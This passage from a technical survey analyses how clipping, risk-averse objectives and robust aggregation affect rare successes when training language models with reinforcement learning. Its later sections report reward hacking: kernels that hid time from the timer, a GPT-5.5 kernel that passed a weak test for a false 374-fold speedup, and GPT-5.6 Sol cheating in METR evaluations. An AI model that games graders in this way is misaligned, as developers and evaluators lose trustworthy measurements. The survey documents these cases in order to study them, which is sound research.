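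*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can trap a learner. Its example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, which the starting policy chooses with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In a simplified version of PPO, sampling an action with a positive reward raises its probability by 20 per cent, at the expense of the other two. At first, sampling the second-best action adds 0.12 to its probability, while sampling the best action adds 0.04. The expected probability of the best action falls from 0.2 to 0.176 after one step and to about 0.001 after six.

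When Wang, He and colleagues simulated this problem and a related one with random starting policies, about 30 per cent of runs got stuck on a worse action. The simplified algorithm exaggerates the danger because it moves every sampled action to its limit, so rewards of 0.5 and 1 have the same effect. To keep runs from getting stuck, they widen the limits for unlikely actions while still bounding the overall difference between the old and new policies.

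In language models, GRPO applies the limit to each token, and a rare response may contain no rare tokens. In the earlier example of a solution with four decisions, each correct with probability 0.3, a 20 per cent rise in each probability raises the success rate from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The limit is therefore much less restrictive here than for a solution that depends on a single token with probability 0.008.

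Rare tokens reach the clipping limit more often when the data is older. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that low-probability tokens can dominate the update when the data is fresh. When the policy has moved far from the one that generated the data, the ratios of these tokens spread out and clipping often removes them, so more likely tokens dominate.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that the upper clipping limit most often blocked in successful responses, after 50 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model. The list includes "Wait" and "Instead", which can mark a change of approach, but also "the", "1" and "+". It ranks tokens by raw counts, so common tokens would appear on it even if clipping affected them at a lower rate than "Wait".

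### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), which describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, introduced the best-known adjustment, Clip-Higher. In early runs with PPO and GRPO, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly, and the responses within some groups became almost identical. The tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that the limit was keeping unlikely tokens from becoming more probable.

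Clip-Higher raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because a wider one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher after the change. The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts, as the developers added each technique to the previous ones.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
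|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off for length | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for long responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, although its share might have differed if the developers had added the techniques in another order. The largest gain, 8 points, came from dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. This fits the calculation that only groups with mixed results contribute to the update.

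For a very unlikely token, the new limit is only slightly looser. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and it needs at least 16 batches to reach 0.5 instead of 22. These updates are large only compared with the old limit, although *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes Clip-Higher as allowing a large update after a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes all tests.

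Small differences can add up over a long training run. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the positions where a trained model's predictions differ most from those of its base model. After training with DAPO, the model's preferred token had a base probability below 0.01 at about 5 per cent of these positions. With another recipe, SimpleRL, this happened at almost none. It was also more common with Clip-Higher than without it.

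### Clipping the weight and keeping the gradient

*From log π to π* (2026) observes that any hard limit on the ratio, including a raised one, discards the gradients of tokens beyond it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a 456-billion-parameter model, identifies this as the main reason GRPO performed poorly in its early experiments. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often mark a fork in the model's reasoning, and the base model gave them low probabilities. After the first update, their ratios tended to exceed the limit, so they contributed nothing to later updates. The developers ran 16 rounds of updates on each batch of responses and found Clip-Higher less effective in this setting.

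Their alternative, CISPO, caps the ratio and then uses it as a fixed weight. Each token contributes

min(ρ, limit) × advantage × ∇ log π

where ρ is its probability ratio. The gradient never disappears, because the cap applies to the weight alone. The table compares the weights for a token in a successful response with an advantage of 1. The CISPO limit of 2 is only an illustration.

| Ratio | No clipping | GRPO, limit 1.2 | Clip-Higher, limit 1.28 | CISPO, limit 2 |
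|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half as many training steps and outperformed both DAPO and GRPO after the same number of steps. The developers acknowledge that capping the weights makes the gradient slightly biased. CISPO also drops the mechanism that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen far enough, so it relies on the capped weights to keep training stable.

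Khatri and colleagues independently tested CISPO with their 8-billion-parameter model, fitting a curve to each run's progress to estimate the pass rate at which it would level off. The estimate was much higher for CISPO than for DAPO's objective. GSPO, which computes one ratio for each whole response, was only marginally worse than CISPO. Since GSPO can still clip an entire response, keeping every token's gradient is probably not the only reason for CISPO's improvement over DAPO.

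Numerical errors can also move a ratio away from 1 before the policy has changed, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used higher precision in the model's output layer, the estimated final pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A ratio limit may therefore remove some tokens because of rounding errors.

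### What clipping protects

Clipping limits the damage one bad contribution can do. In the earlier example of 19 honest workers and one that sent −10, a limit of 0.1 on each contribution changes the average from −0.49 to +0.0044. The update points the right way and has 44 per cent of the true gradient's size. This works because the honest workers send similar gradients. If each instead sent the gradient of a single rollout, their clipped contributions would average 0.0011, and the bad worker's −0.1 would outweigh all 19 combined.

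Experiments by Garg and colleagues suggested that limiting the ratio also keeps training stable when it reuses data. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* by analysing simplified versions of PPO. In their analysis, penalising moves away from a recent policy makes optimisation efficient, and clipping keeps a few very large ratios from increasing the number of samples the learner needs.

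Huang and colleagues also show that good responses can become rare without any clipping, so removing a clip does not guarantee that a policy will keep its rare successes. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least one sixth. REINFORCE with exact gradients first drives that probability close to zero, even while the average reward rises, and may then need exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty for moving away from the most recent policy, with regular resets, prevents this, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not.

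### Clipping on hard problems

Two studies from 2026 loosened ratio clipping and did not find the largest benefit on hard problems, where we would expect it if clipping were the main obstacle to learning from rare successes.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems it almost never solved, even with many attempts. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6 per cent of them. Raising the upper clipping limit, as in Clip-Higher, increased entropy sharply but did not meaningfully increase the share of problems the model could solve within eight attempts.

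They suggest that one or a few gradient steps cannot make a whole rare solution likely. Instead, the steps give too much probability to some of its tokens, often words such as "Wait" and "maybe" that lead to uncertain continuations, and the model's output becomes more random. Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution during training worked better, and the model solved 10 per cent more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. At such low success rates, the shortage of successes held training back more than the limit on their influence did.

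Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that did produce successes. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model three times and tracked the problems it initially solved in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. In all three runs, 26 per cent of these problems improved steadily, while 30 per cent stayed below a 10 per cent success rate despite some correct responses. Another 24 per cent had at least one run with no correct responses.

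Tokens were clipped at about the same rate in the unlearned problems as in easy problems and in hard problems that the model learned, which suggests that clipping did not cause the failures. Clip-Higher did not help, and neither did removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chen, He and Zhao also replayed earlier successes so that each problem had exactly one correct response in every group of eight, and the gap remained.

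Both studies varied only the limit on the probability ratio, which leaves the signal from a success intact on the first update. They did not test limits on advantages or individual gradients, which shrink that signal from the start.

The unlearned problems did stand out in the direction of their gradients. Chen, He and Zhao computed a gradient from the correct responses to each problem and measured how closely the gradients aligned. Those of the unlearned problems aligned poorly with the rest and with one another. A limit on size or on the ratio does not single out such gradients, but Krum could discard them.

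## How discarding high returns stalls exploration

Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a fixed set of images, so a digit that an aggregation rule discarded at one step was just as common at the next. A reinforcement learner instead generates its own data. If a filter discards a success, the policy does not become more likely to succeed, so the next batch contains as few successes as the last one, and the filter discards those too.

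### The feedback loop in the running example

With small steps, training follows a nearly smooth curve on which θ changes at the rate of the average update. One unit of time on this curve is 1 divided by the step size, so with a step size of 0.1 it is ten updates. The success rate p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as θ, which gives two speeds:

- full gradient: dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)²
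- median of single rollouts: dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p² = p³(1 − p)

The median equals a failure's contribution, p², as long as most rollouts fail. The time needed to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5 is the integral of 1 divided by the speed:

full gradient: ∫ dp / (p²(1 − p)²) = [ 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p ] ≈ 108

median: ∫ dp / (p³(1 − p)) = [ ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p − 1/(2p²) ] ≈ 5,100

Learning with the median takes about 47 times as long, and without a baseline the median stays at zero, so learning never starts. In a batch of 100 rollouts, at least 50 would have to succeed to move the median, and at p = 0.01 the probability of that is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

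The same calculation works for other update rules.

| Update | Rate of change of θ | Time from 1% to 50% success | Share of that time spent between 1% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on the right answer | 1 − p | 5.6 | 13% |
| GRPO with large groups | √(p(1 − p)) | 20 | 30% |
| Full policy gradient | p(1 − p) | 108 | 48% |
| Each contribution clipped at 0.1 | 0.1p + p²(1 − p), up to p = 0.32 | 795 | 56% |
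| Median | p² | 5,100 | 75% |
| Median without a baseline | 0 | never | – |

The last column shows the feedback. All these rules speed up as successes become more common, but the median depends so strongly on p that the first doubling of p takes three quarters of its total time. The median is also slower relative to the full gradient when success starts out rarer. Starting from p = 0.001, the full gradient needs about 1,010 time units and the median about 501,000.

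### Slow starts without a filter

Part of the delay occurs even without a filter. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the learning speed of a policy gradient for the same kind of sigmoid policy and compares it with supervised learning. The policy gradient's speed has an extra factor of p, which the paper attributes to the data, since a policy that rarely succeeds generates few examples worth learning from. For GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a change in p per step proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which agrees with the table.

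A long plateau does not prove that a filter is discarding successes, because training can be very slow even with an exact gradient. In an experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the starting policy gave the best of three actions a probability of 0.01, the second-best 0.05 and the worst 0.94. The policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations.

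A filter can make the plateaus caused by interference between tasks much longer. Schaul and colleagues studied a policy that learns two tasks with partly shared parameters, so progress on one can lower the success rate on the other. The policy often mastered one task and then stalled before learning the second. The stall disappeared when either each task had its own parameters or the training data didn't come from the current policy. If an easier task pushes the harder task's success rate p down from 0.01 to 0.001, recovery takes about nine times as long with the full gradient and about 98 times as long with the median.

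The opposite adjustment gives rare successes more weight. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tested several such rules, including one that divides a problem's update by its success rate. In the running example, that division turns p(1 − p) into 1 − p, the rate for supervised learning, and cuts the time from 108 to 5.6. This assumes batches large enough to measure p, and groups of 16 are too small when p is 0.01.

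In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model initially solved about 2.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic puzzles. After training, it solved about 80 per cent with the new weights and 74 per cent with GRPO. The curves were similar up to about 74 per cent, so the gain came from problems that were still hard late in training, not from a faster start. The new weights made no clear difference to two other models, which began with success rates of 30 to 40 per cent.

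Losing some successes doesn't always cause a stall either. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports training in which the checking software marked correct answers as wrong because of their format. The model first unlearned that format, then received valid rewards and reached a final reward similar to that of a model trained without checking errors.

Similarly, the trimmed mean over 20 workers with 10 rollouts each keeps about 30 per cent of the true gradient at p = 0.01 and more as p rises, so training should take at most three or four times as long. A lasting stall requires a rule that removes nearly every success for as long as successes are in the minority or score higher than the rest.

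### Training on the worst rollouts

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is the clearest formal example of such a rule. Its users care about bad outcomes more than average ones, for example in driving, surgery or finance. A common objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return of the worst fraction α of rollouts. Here α is the risk level, often 0.01 to 0.05, not the contamination fraction.

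To raise CVaR, the standard policy gradient method (CVaR-PG) samples N rollouts and finds the return q that marks off the worst αN of them. It then computes

(1/(αN)) × Σ (R − q) × ∇ log π, summed over rollouts with R ≤ q

where R is a rollout's return. The weight R − q is never positive, so the method only makes bad rollouts less probable and never directly reinforces a good one. At α = 0.05 it discards 95 per cent of the data. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, equate this with a 20-fold loss of sample efficiency.

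In the running example, with p = 0.01, the worst 5 per cent of rollouts are all failures with a return of 0, so q is 0, every weight is 0 and the policy does not change. Better estimates would not help, because the objective, the average return of the worst 5 per cent, is 0 for any policy that succeeds less than 95 per cent of the time.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small maze. The program earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The program has no advance information about whether the guard is there.

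The expected fee on the short path is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points. A detour loses more than that, so the short path has the best average return. But in the worst 5 per cent of trips along it, the fee averages about 76 points, so the long path is the right choice at a risk level of 0.05.

CVaR-PG did not settle on the long path. At the start of training, about 70 per cent of rollouts reached the target by the short path and about 10 per cent by the long one. The worst returns came from meeting the guard, so the policy learned to avoid the short path, and by about the 15th batch the share of rollouts taking the long path had risen to as much as 50 per cent. But the optimiser used only the worst 20 of the 400 rollouts in each batch, and these never included one that took the long path.

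After about ten batches, the worst 20 rollouts in most batches had wandered until the step penalty reached its limit. They all returned −32, so every weight was zero. By the 30th batch, as many as 90 per cent of rollouts reached neither the guard nor the target. The policy had found the solution by chance in up to half of its attempts and then lost it because nothing reinforced it.

### Blindness to success

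Greenberg and colleagues call the cause a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its rollouts all have the same return. When β is larger than α, the worst αN rollouts usually all fall within the barrier, so the gradient vanishes. Discrete rewards make these barriers common. With a 0-or-1 reward, a policy that succeeds with probability p always has a barrier of width 1 − p.

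They call the resulting stall blindness to success. Formally, it is a run of n training steps in which the threshold q never rises above the barrier, so that no better return reaches the optimiser. Their Theorem 1 states that, starting from a policy with a β-tail barrier, the probability of avoiding blindness during the next n steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For q to rise above the barrier, at least a fraction 1 − α of the batch must have returns above it, but the expected fraction is only 1 − β. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded quantities deviates from its mean, limits the probability of such a batch to exp(−2N(β − α)²). If q does not rise above the barrier, every rollout is either above the threshold and discarded, or equal to it and given a weight of zero. The policy then does not change, so the next batch comes from the same distribution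 and the same argument applies.

The paper's numerical example uses a risk level of 0.05, a barrier of 0.25 and batches of 400 rollouts. About 300 rollouts in each batch would be better than the barrier, but escaping requires 380 such rollouts. The chance of even one escape in a million steps is below 10⁻⁷.

Larger batches make an escape less likely because the batch size N appears in the exponent. More rollouts per worker help when the filter takes a median over workers, but CVaR-PG ranks single rollouts, so a larger batch only makes the ranking more reliable.

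The theorem assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Adam, the optimiser in the maze experiment, carries over part of its earlier updates, so it can still change the policy when the gradient is zero. This momentum came from the same gradients that had led the policy to the barrier, and it was too weak to carry the policy past it.

### Phasing the filter in

To prevent blindness to success, Greenberg and colleagues start with a risk level of 1, which uses every rollout, and lower it steadily to the target over the first 80 per cent of training. No barrier can be wider than a risk level of 1, so early successes reach the optimiser. In the maze, this soft-risk schedule reached 0.05 at step 200 of 250.

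The schedule alone produced the wrong policy. While the risk level was high, training favoured the short path, which has the highest average return. By the time the risk level had fallen far enough to penalise the guard, the policy no longer sampled the long path. Starting from a policy trained on average returns had the same effect.

The full method, CeSoR, therefore also changes the sampling. It learns which conditions lead to bad returns and generates more episodes with those conditions. In the maze, these episodes have more frequent and more expensive guards. The maze results cover all four combinations of using or omitting each change.

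| | Risk level fixed at 0.05 | Risk level lowered gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | stalled | short path |
| More episodes with costly guards | stalled | long path |

In a driving game with a risk level of 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent compared with the baselines. CVaR-PG did worse in that game than ordinary training on CVaR, the measure it was supposed to improve. CeSoR needs some control over the training environment, which is possible in a simulator but not in many real settings.

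In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the same two reasons for the failure of CVaR-PG: it discards most rollouts, and its gradient vanishes when the worst returns are equal. They mix the risk-averse policy with one trained to maximize the average return. The second policy learns from every rollout and reaches rewards often enough that the worst returns are no longer all equal. The approach works best where the two policies would choose the same action in most situations.

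All these experiments test a method that deliberately discards high returns to optimize an objective other than the average return. They show that discarding high returns can stall exploration, but not how often robust aggregation causes this. In the maze, the discarded successes made up as much as half of a batch, so they were not rare. Unlike the method tested, the median and Krum do not use returns at all.

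### Capping returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen et al., 2025) keeps every rollout and replaces its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. The paper proves that if C equals the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR, the same objective that discarding serves.

The proof splits a policy's rollouts into the worst fraction α and the rest. Capping can only lower returns, so the worst fraction adds at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the capped average. The rest adds at most (1 − α) × C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits because its worst returns are at or below C and the rest are at or above it. Any other policy with the same capped average must also reach both limits, so it has the same CVaR.

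Nobody knows the right cap before training, so Mead and colleagues estimate it from the α-quantile of the current policy's returns, moving the cap part of the way towards the new estimate after each update. In the running example, that estimate would be 0 until p passed 0.95. Until then, every capped return would be 0, and learning would stall as it does with CVaR-PG. Mead and colleagues guard against this with a minimum cap, usually set slightly above the return of a policy that does nothing.

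With a minimum cap of 0.1 in the running example, the gradient would be a tenth of its full size. It would take about 1,080 time units for p to reach 0.5, whereas under CVaR-PG it would never reach that value.

Mead and colleagues compared their method with CVaR-PG and with CVaR-PPO, a stronger version that applies PPO to the worst rollouts only.

| Task | Risk level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | Return Capping did best; CVaR-PG learned to bet almost nothing |
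| Choosing roads for a vehicle | 0.05 | CVaR-PPO did about as well, except that 2 of its 8 runs never learned to reach the goal |
| Guarded maze, continuous positions | 0.05 | Best policy in 6 of 6 runs with Return Capping, 2 of 6 with CVaR-PPO and 0 of 6 with CVaR-PG |
| Guarded maze, grid | 0.2 | CVaR-PPO also found the best policy but needed about twice as many steps |
| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | Return Capping landed safely; CVaR-PPO stayed overcautious and stopped improving |

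Mead and colleagues made the continuous maze harder than the original by removing the 32-point limit on step penalties. CVaR-PPO is the fairer comparison for Return Capping, since both use PPO. The difference in their results comes mainly from how each method treats the better rollouts. It is large in the continuous maze, although six runs per method is a small sample.

The results depend on the minimum cap. In Lunar Lander, the usual minimum did not work reliably, and Mead and colleagues had to derive one from a policy that took 400,000 steps to train. In both mazes, the theorem's recommended value gave the worst results, and the policy settled on the short path. They suggest that a high cap rewards the short path before the policy has explored the long one. A low cap makes all routes to the target equally good at first, so the policy keeps trying several. Discarding information about how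 good a success was can therefore help exploration, as long as the policy still learns that it was a success.

### Quantile gradients

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) keeps the discarding rule and adds a second training signal that uses all the data. CVaR at level α equals the average of the return quantiles at levels below α, so a learner can also raise CVaR by raising those quantiles. The new objective is a weighted sum of CVaR in its usual form and this quantile average. The two forms are equal for any policy, but their gradient estimates use different rollouts.

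In the second form, a network learns to predict the quantiles of the future return from each situation. An outcome above the predicted quantile at level β raises the prediction with a weight of β, and an outcome below it lowers the prediction with a weight of 1 − β. The policy update uses similar weights. At a level of 0.1, a good outcome counts for 0.1 and a bad one for 0.9, however extreme either is. A success has a small, bounded influence, whereas under CVaR-PG it has none.

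They tested the method on a maze, Lunar Lander and an inverted pendulum, with ten runs each and only 20 rollouts per update. At the maze's risk level of 0.1, CVaR-PG learned from only two rollouts per update and failed to find a reasonable policy. Return Capping reached high returns in the maze but did not choose the safe path in every run, while the quantile method quickly settled on it. In Lunar Lander, only the quantile method landed on the safe side almost every time. On the pendulum, CVaR-PG slowly learned to avoid risk, while Return Capping learned faster but kept entering the risky region.

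These results do not contradict those of Mead and colleagues, because the two groups ran Return Capping differently. To isolate the effect of each objective, Luo and Delage removed PPO's ratio clipping from all the methods they compared, except for part of the mixture method. They leave open whether the quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting policy. Reducing the update's weight to zero during training would restore the convergence properties of CVaR-PG, and by then the policy should have left the flat region.

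### What a cap preserves

Capping returns above the return of a failure still leaves successes with higher returns than failures. The first success therefore makes further successes more likely, and these reinforce the behaviour again. The cap removes differences among the returns above it, but with a 0-or-1 reward all successes have the same return, so the only drawback is a smaller update.

A cap derived from typical values in the current batch can fall to the size of a failure's contribution, and gradient clipping carries the same risk. In the running example, training takes 795 time units with a fixed limit of 0.1 on each contribution, compared with 5,100 with the median. But if the system sets the limit to the median length of the contributions in each batch, the limit at p = 0.01 is 0.0001, and every success shrinks to the size of a failure. The average update is then p², the same as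 with the median, so training again takes 5,100 time units even though the system discards no rollouts.

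## Telling a rare success from a false one

The delays calculated so far assume that every success is genuine. But an unusually high reward may instead come from a measurement error, a flaw in the grading software or a forgery by a Byzantine worker. Reinforcing a false success teaches the policy the wrong behaviour, which is the best reason for filtering out unusually high rewards.

A rewarded rollout is most likely to be false when genuine successes are rare. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. At a success rate of p = 0.5, about 1 per cent of the rewarded rollouts are false. At p = 0.01, 1 per cent of all rollouts are genuine successes and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99 per cent are wrong but rewarded, so about half of the rewarded rollouts are false. At p = 0.001, the false share is about 91 per cent, and a learner that reinforces every rewarded rollout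 mostly learns to produce the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

### Noise in the measured reward

Filters work best when extreme rewards have nothing to do with the policy's behaviour. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Their ROAM method estimates how well a given policy would perform, and their ROOM method searches for a better policy. Both split the dataset into K parts, estimate the expected return of each action separately on each part, and take the median of the K estimates, a technique called median of means.

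The test of ROAM used 100 recorded attempts at balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards. ROAM's estimates were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as those of non-robust methods, and the advantage shrank as the noise became less heavy-tailed. On simulated robot and kitchen tasks, ROOM scored 1.3 to 3 times as high as the standard algorithm. Averaging the K estimates instead of taking their median did not give this protection, so the gain came from the median and not from splitting the data.

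The added noise was symmetric with a mean of zero and did not depend on the program's actions, so suppressing it lost no information. Rare successes are extreme values that depend on the actions, and they all lie on one side. If successes make up 1 per cent of the record and each part has well under 69 attempts, the median of the parts' estimated success rates is usually zero, as is the median over workers.

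### Errors that grow with the reward

Averaging many measurements reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct a grader that overrates a particular response every time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed this problem for reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's responses. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error.

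Developers often limit the effect of such errors by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may fail if these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their distribution's tail falls off more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero, although their responses are no more valuable than the starting model's.

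For example, if X follows the power law used earlier to compare the median with the mean, its average is 1.5 and it exceeds a threshold t with probability 1/t³. The starting model then produces an error above 100 in one response out of a million. A policy that produces such errors in one response out of 100 doubles the average error to about 3, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Another policy reaches the same average by producing errors above 10,000 in one response out of 10,000, at a KL divergence of 0.002. Nearly all of its responses are the same as before, so their average true value hardly changes. If the errors followed an exponential distribution, doubling their average would require a KL divergence of at least 0.31.

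A second theorem covers selecting only the responses with the highest rewards. If the error X is independent of the true value V and has a much heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected responses back to the average for all responses, because the highest rewards then come from the largest errors. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected responses keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues concede that X and V are probably not independent in practice.

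They also examined two open reward models of the time. The scores of text written by a language model looked roughly Gaussian, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains. The theory therefore describes a possible failure that those models did not clearly show. A bounded reward prevents this failure because no single error can be enormous. But under a 0-or-1 reward, a false success still counts as much as a genuine one.

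### High scores from exploited graders

Training language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips, is a practical test of telling rare successes from false ones. The reward is usually the speedup over a reference program, so it has no fixed upper limit, and many of the highest scores have turned out to be false.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CUDA-L1* that 82 of the 250 programs from their initial training hid part of their running time from the timer. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. With corrected timing and further safeguards, the trained system's average speedup was 3.12-fold and its median 1.42-fold. On one problem, however, it achieved a 64-fold speedup by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a calculation that gives the same result with far fewer operations. A filter that rejected every speedup above 18-fold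 would have discarded this genuine improvement.

An even larger false value appears in *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study of finished models. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged, which is correct only if no number is negative. The standard test used no negative numbers, so the kernel passed and the benchmark reported a 374-fold speedup.

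Stricter tests and a faster reference program reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than that reference. Exploits explain only part of this drop. On problems with a single operation, the stricter tests lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference reduced it by another 23 per cent. On problems with several operations, the faster reference lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

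Some exploits earn ordinary rewards, so a filter for extreme speedups would miss them. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) points out that a model can copy the reference program, pass the correctness check and get a speedup of about 1.0. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit, including programs that define a new kernel but never run it.

Such a copy can still become an outlier within its group. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) saw frequent copying when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that was too weak for the task. They suggest that the copies were often the only responses with a positive reward, and that normalising the advantages then reinforced them disproportionately. In their groups of 16, a lone copy among 15 failures would get an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone genuine success. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter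 model and gave zero reward to any response that used the reference library's ready-made operations, regardless of its score.

How evaluators count exploits can also determine the result of an evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

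| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Treating the attempts as missing data, which is the closest equivalent to an outlier filter, left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This explains the very wide interval. In the running example, removing the learner's doubtful successes on a hard problem may likewise remove all the evidence about that problem.

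### Two worlds with the same data

No filter that uses only the contributions can solve this problem in general. The argument has four premises, in which e is the contamination fraction, written α in earlier sections.

1. Each contribution comes from an untrusted source with probability e, and the server does not know which ones do.
2. The server sees the contributions but cannot check whether the rollouts really succeeded.
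3. An untrusted source can send exactly what an honest success or an honest failure would produce.
4. The server does not know the honest success rate in advance.

In world A, honest rollouts succeed with probability p, and the untrusted sources are silent attackers that always report failure. A success therefore appears in a fraction (1 − e)p of all contributions. In world B, honest rollouts never succeed, but each untrusted source forges a success with probability s. A success then appears in a fraction e × s of all contributions. The two worlds produce the same data if

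e × s = (1 − e)p

Since s is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. The attackers can therefore choose a suitable s whenever (1 − e)p is at most e, which is the same as

p ≤ e/(1 − e)

With e = 10 per cent and p = 1 per cent, successes make up 0.9 per cent of the contributions in world A. Attackers in world B can match this by forging a success in 9 per cent of their contributions.

| Contamination fraction e | Success rates that forgeries can imitate |
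|---|---|
| 1% | up to 1.0% |
| 5% | up to 5.3% |
| 10% | up to 11.1% |
| 20% | up to 25% |

Any rule that uses only these data must behave the same way in both worlds. Keeping the successes reinforces forgeries in world B, while removing them discards the genuine successes that supply 99 per cent of the gradient in world A at p = 0.01. This is also why robust aggregation has an error floor that more data cannot lower.

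Higher success rates remove only part of the ambiguity. With e = 10 per cent, a true success rate of 30 per cent and attackers who never report a success produce the same data as a true rate of 19 per cent and attackers who always forge one. The server can infer that some successes are genuine but cannot identify which.

The first premise fails if the server can track each worker over time. Suppose 2 of 20 workers are Byzantine and all the honest ones attempt the same problems. After 1,000 rollouts each at p = 0.01, an honest worker will have about ten successes in world A and none in world B. If only two workers report any successes, they are probably forging them. But when workers have different problems, the server again can't easily tell forgery from real success, because two honest workers may be the only ones whose problems the policy can solve.

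Relaxing the fourth premise requires trusted rollouts. If the server runs 300 of its own rollouts on the same problems and none succeeds, a success rate of 1 per cent or more is unlikely, because the chance of 300 failures in a row would be at most 5 per cent. The test needs more rollouts when successes are rarer, about 3,000 for a success rate of 0.1 per cent.

False successes can produce the same rewards as real ones even when every worker is honest. If no attempts succeed but the grader accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, the rewards are the same as with a 1 per cent success rate and a perfect grader. Tracking workers would not help here, and neither would trusted rollouts if the same grader scored them.

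### Checking a success again

Relaxing the second premise is most useful, because a server that can check a result doesn't have to judge it by its rarity. The server can repeat the comparison with a known answer, run the tests again, or replay the rollout.

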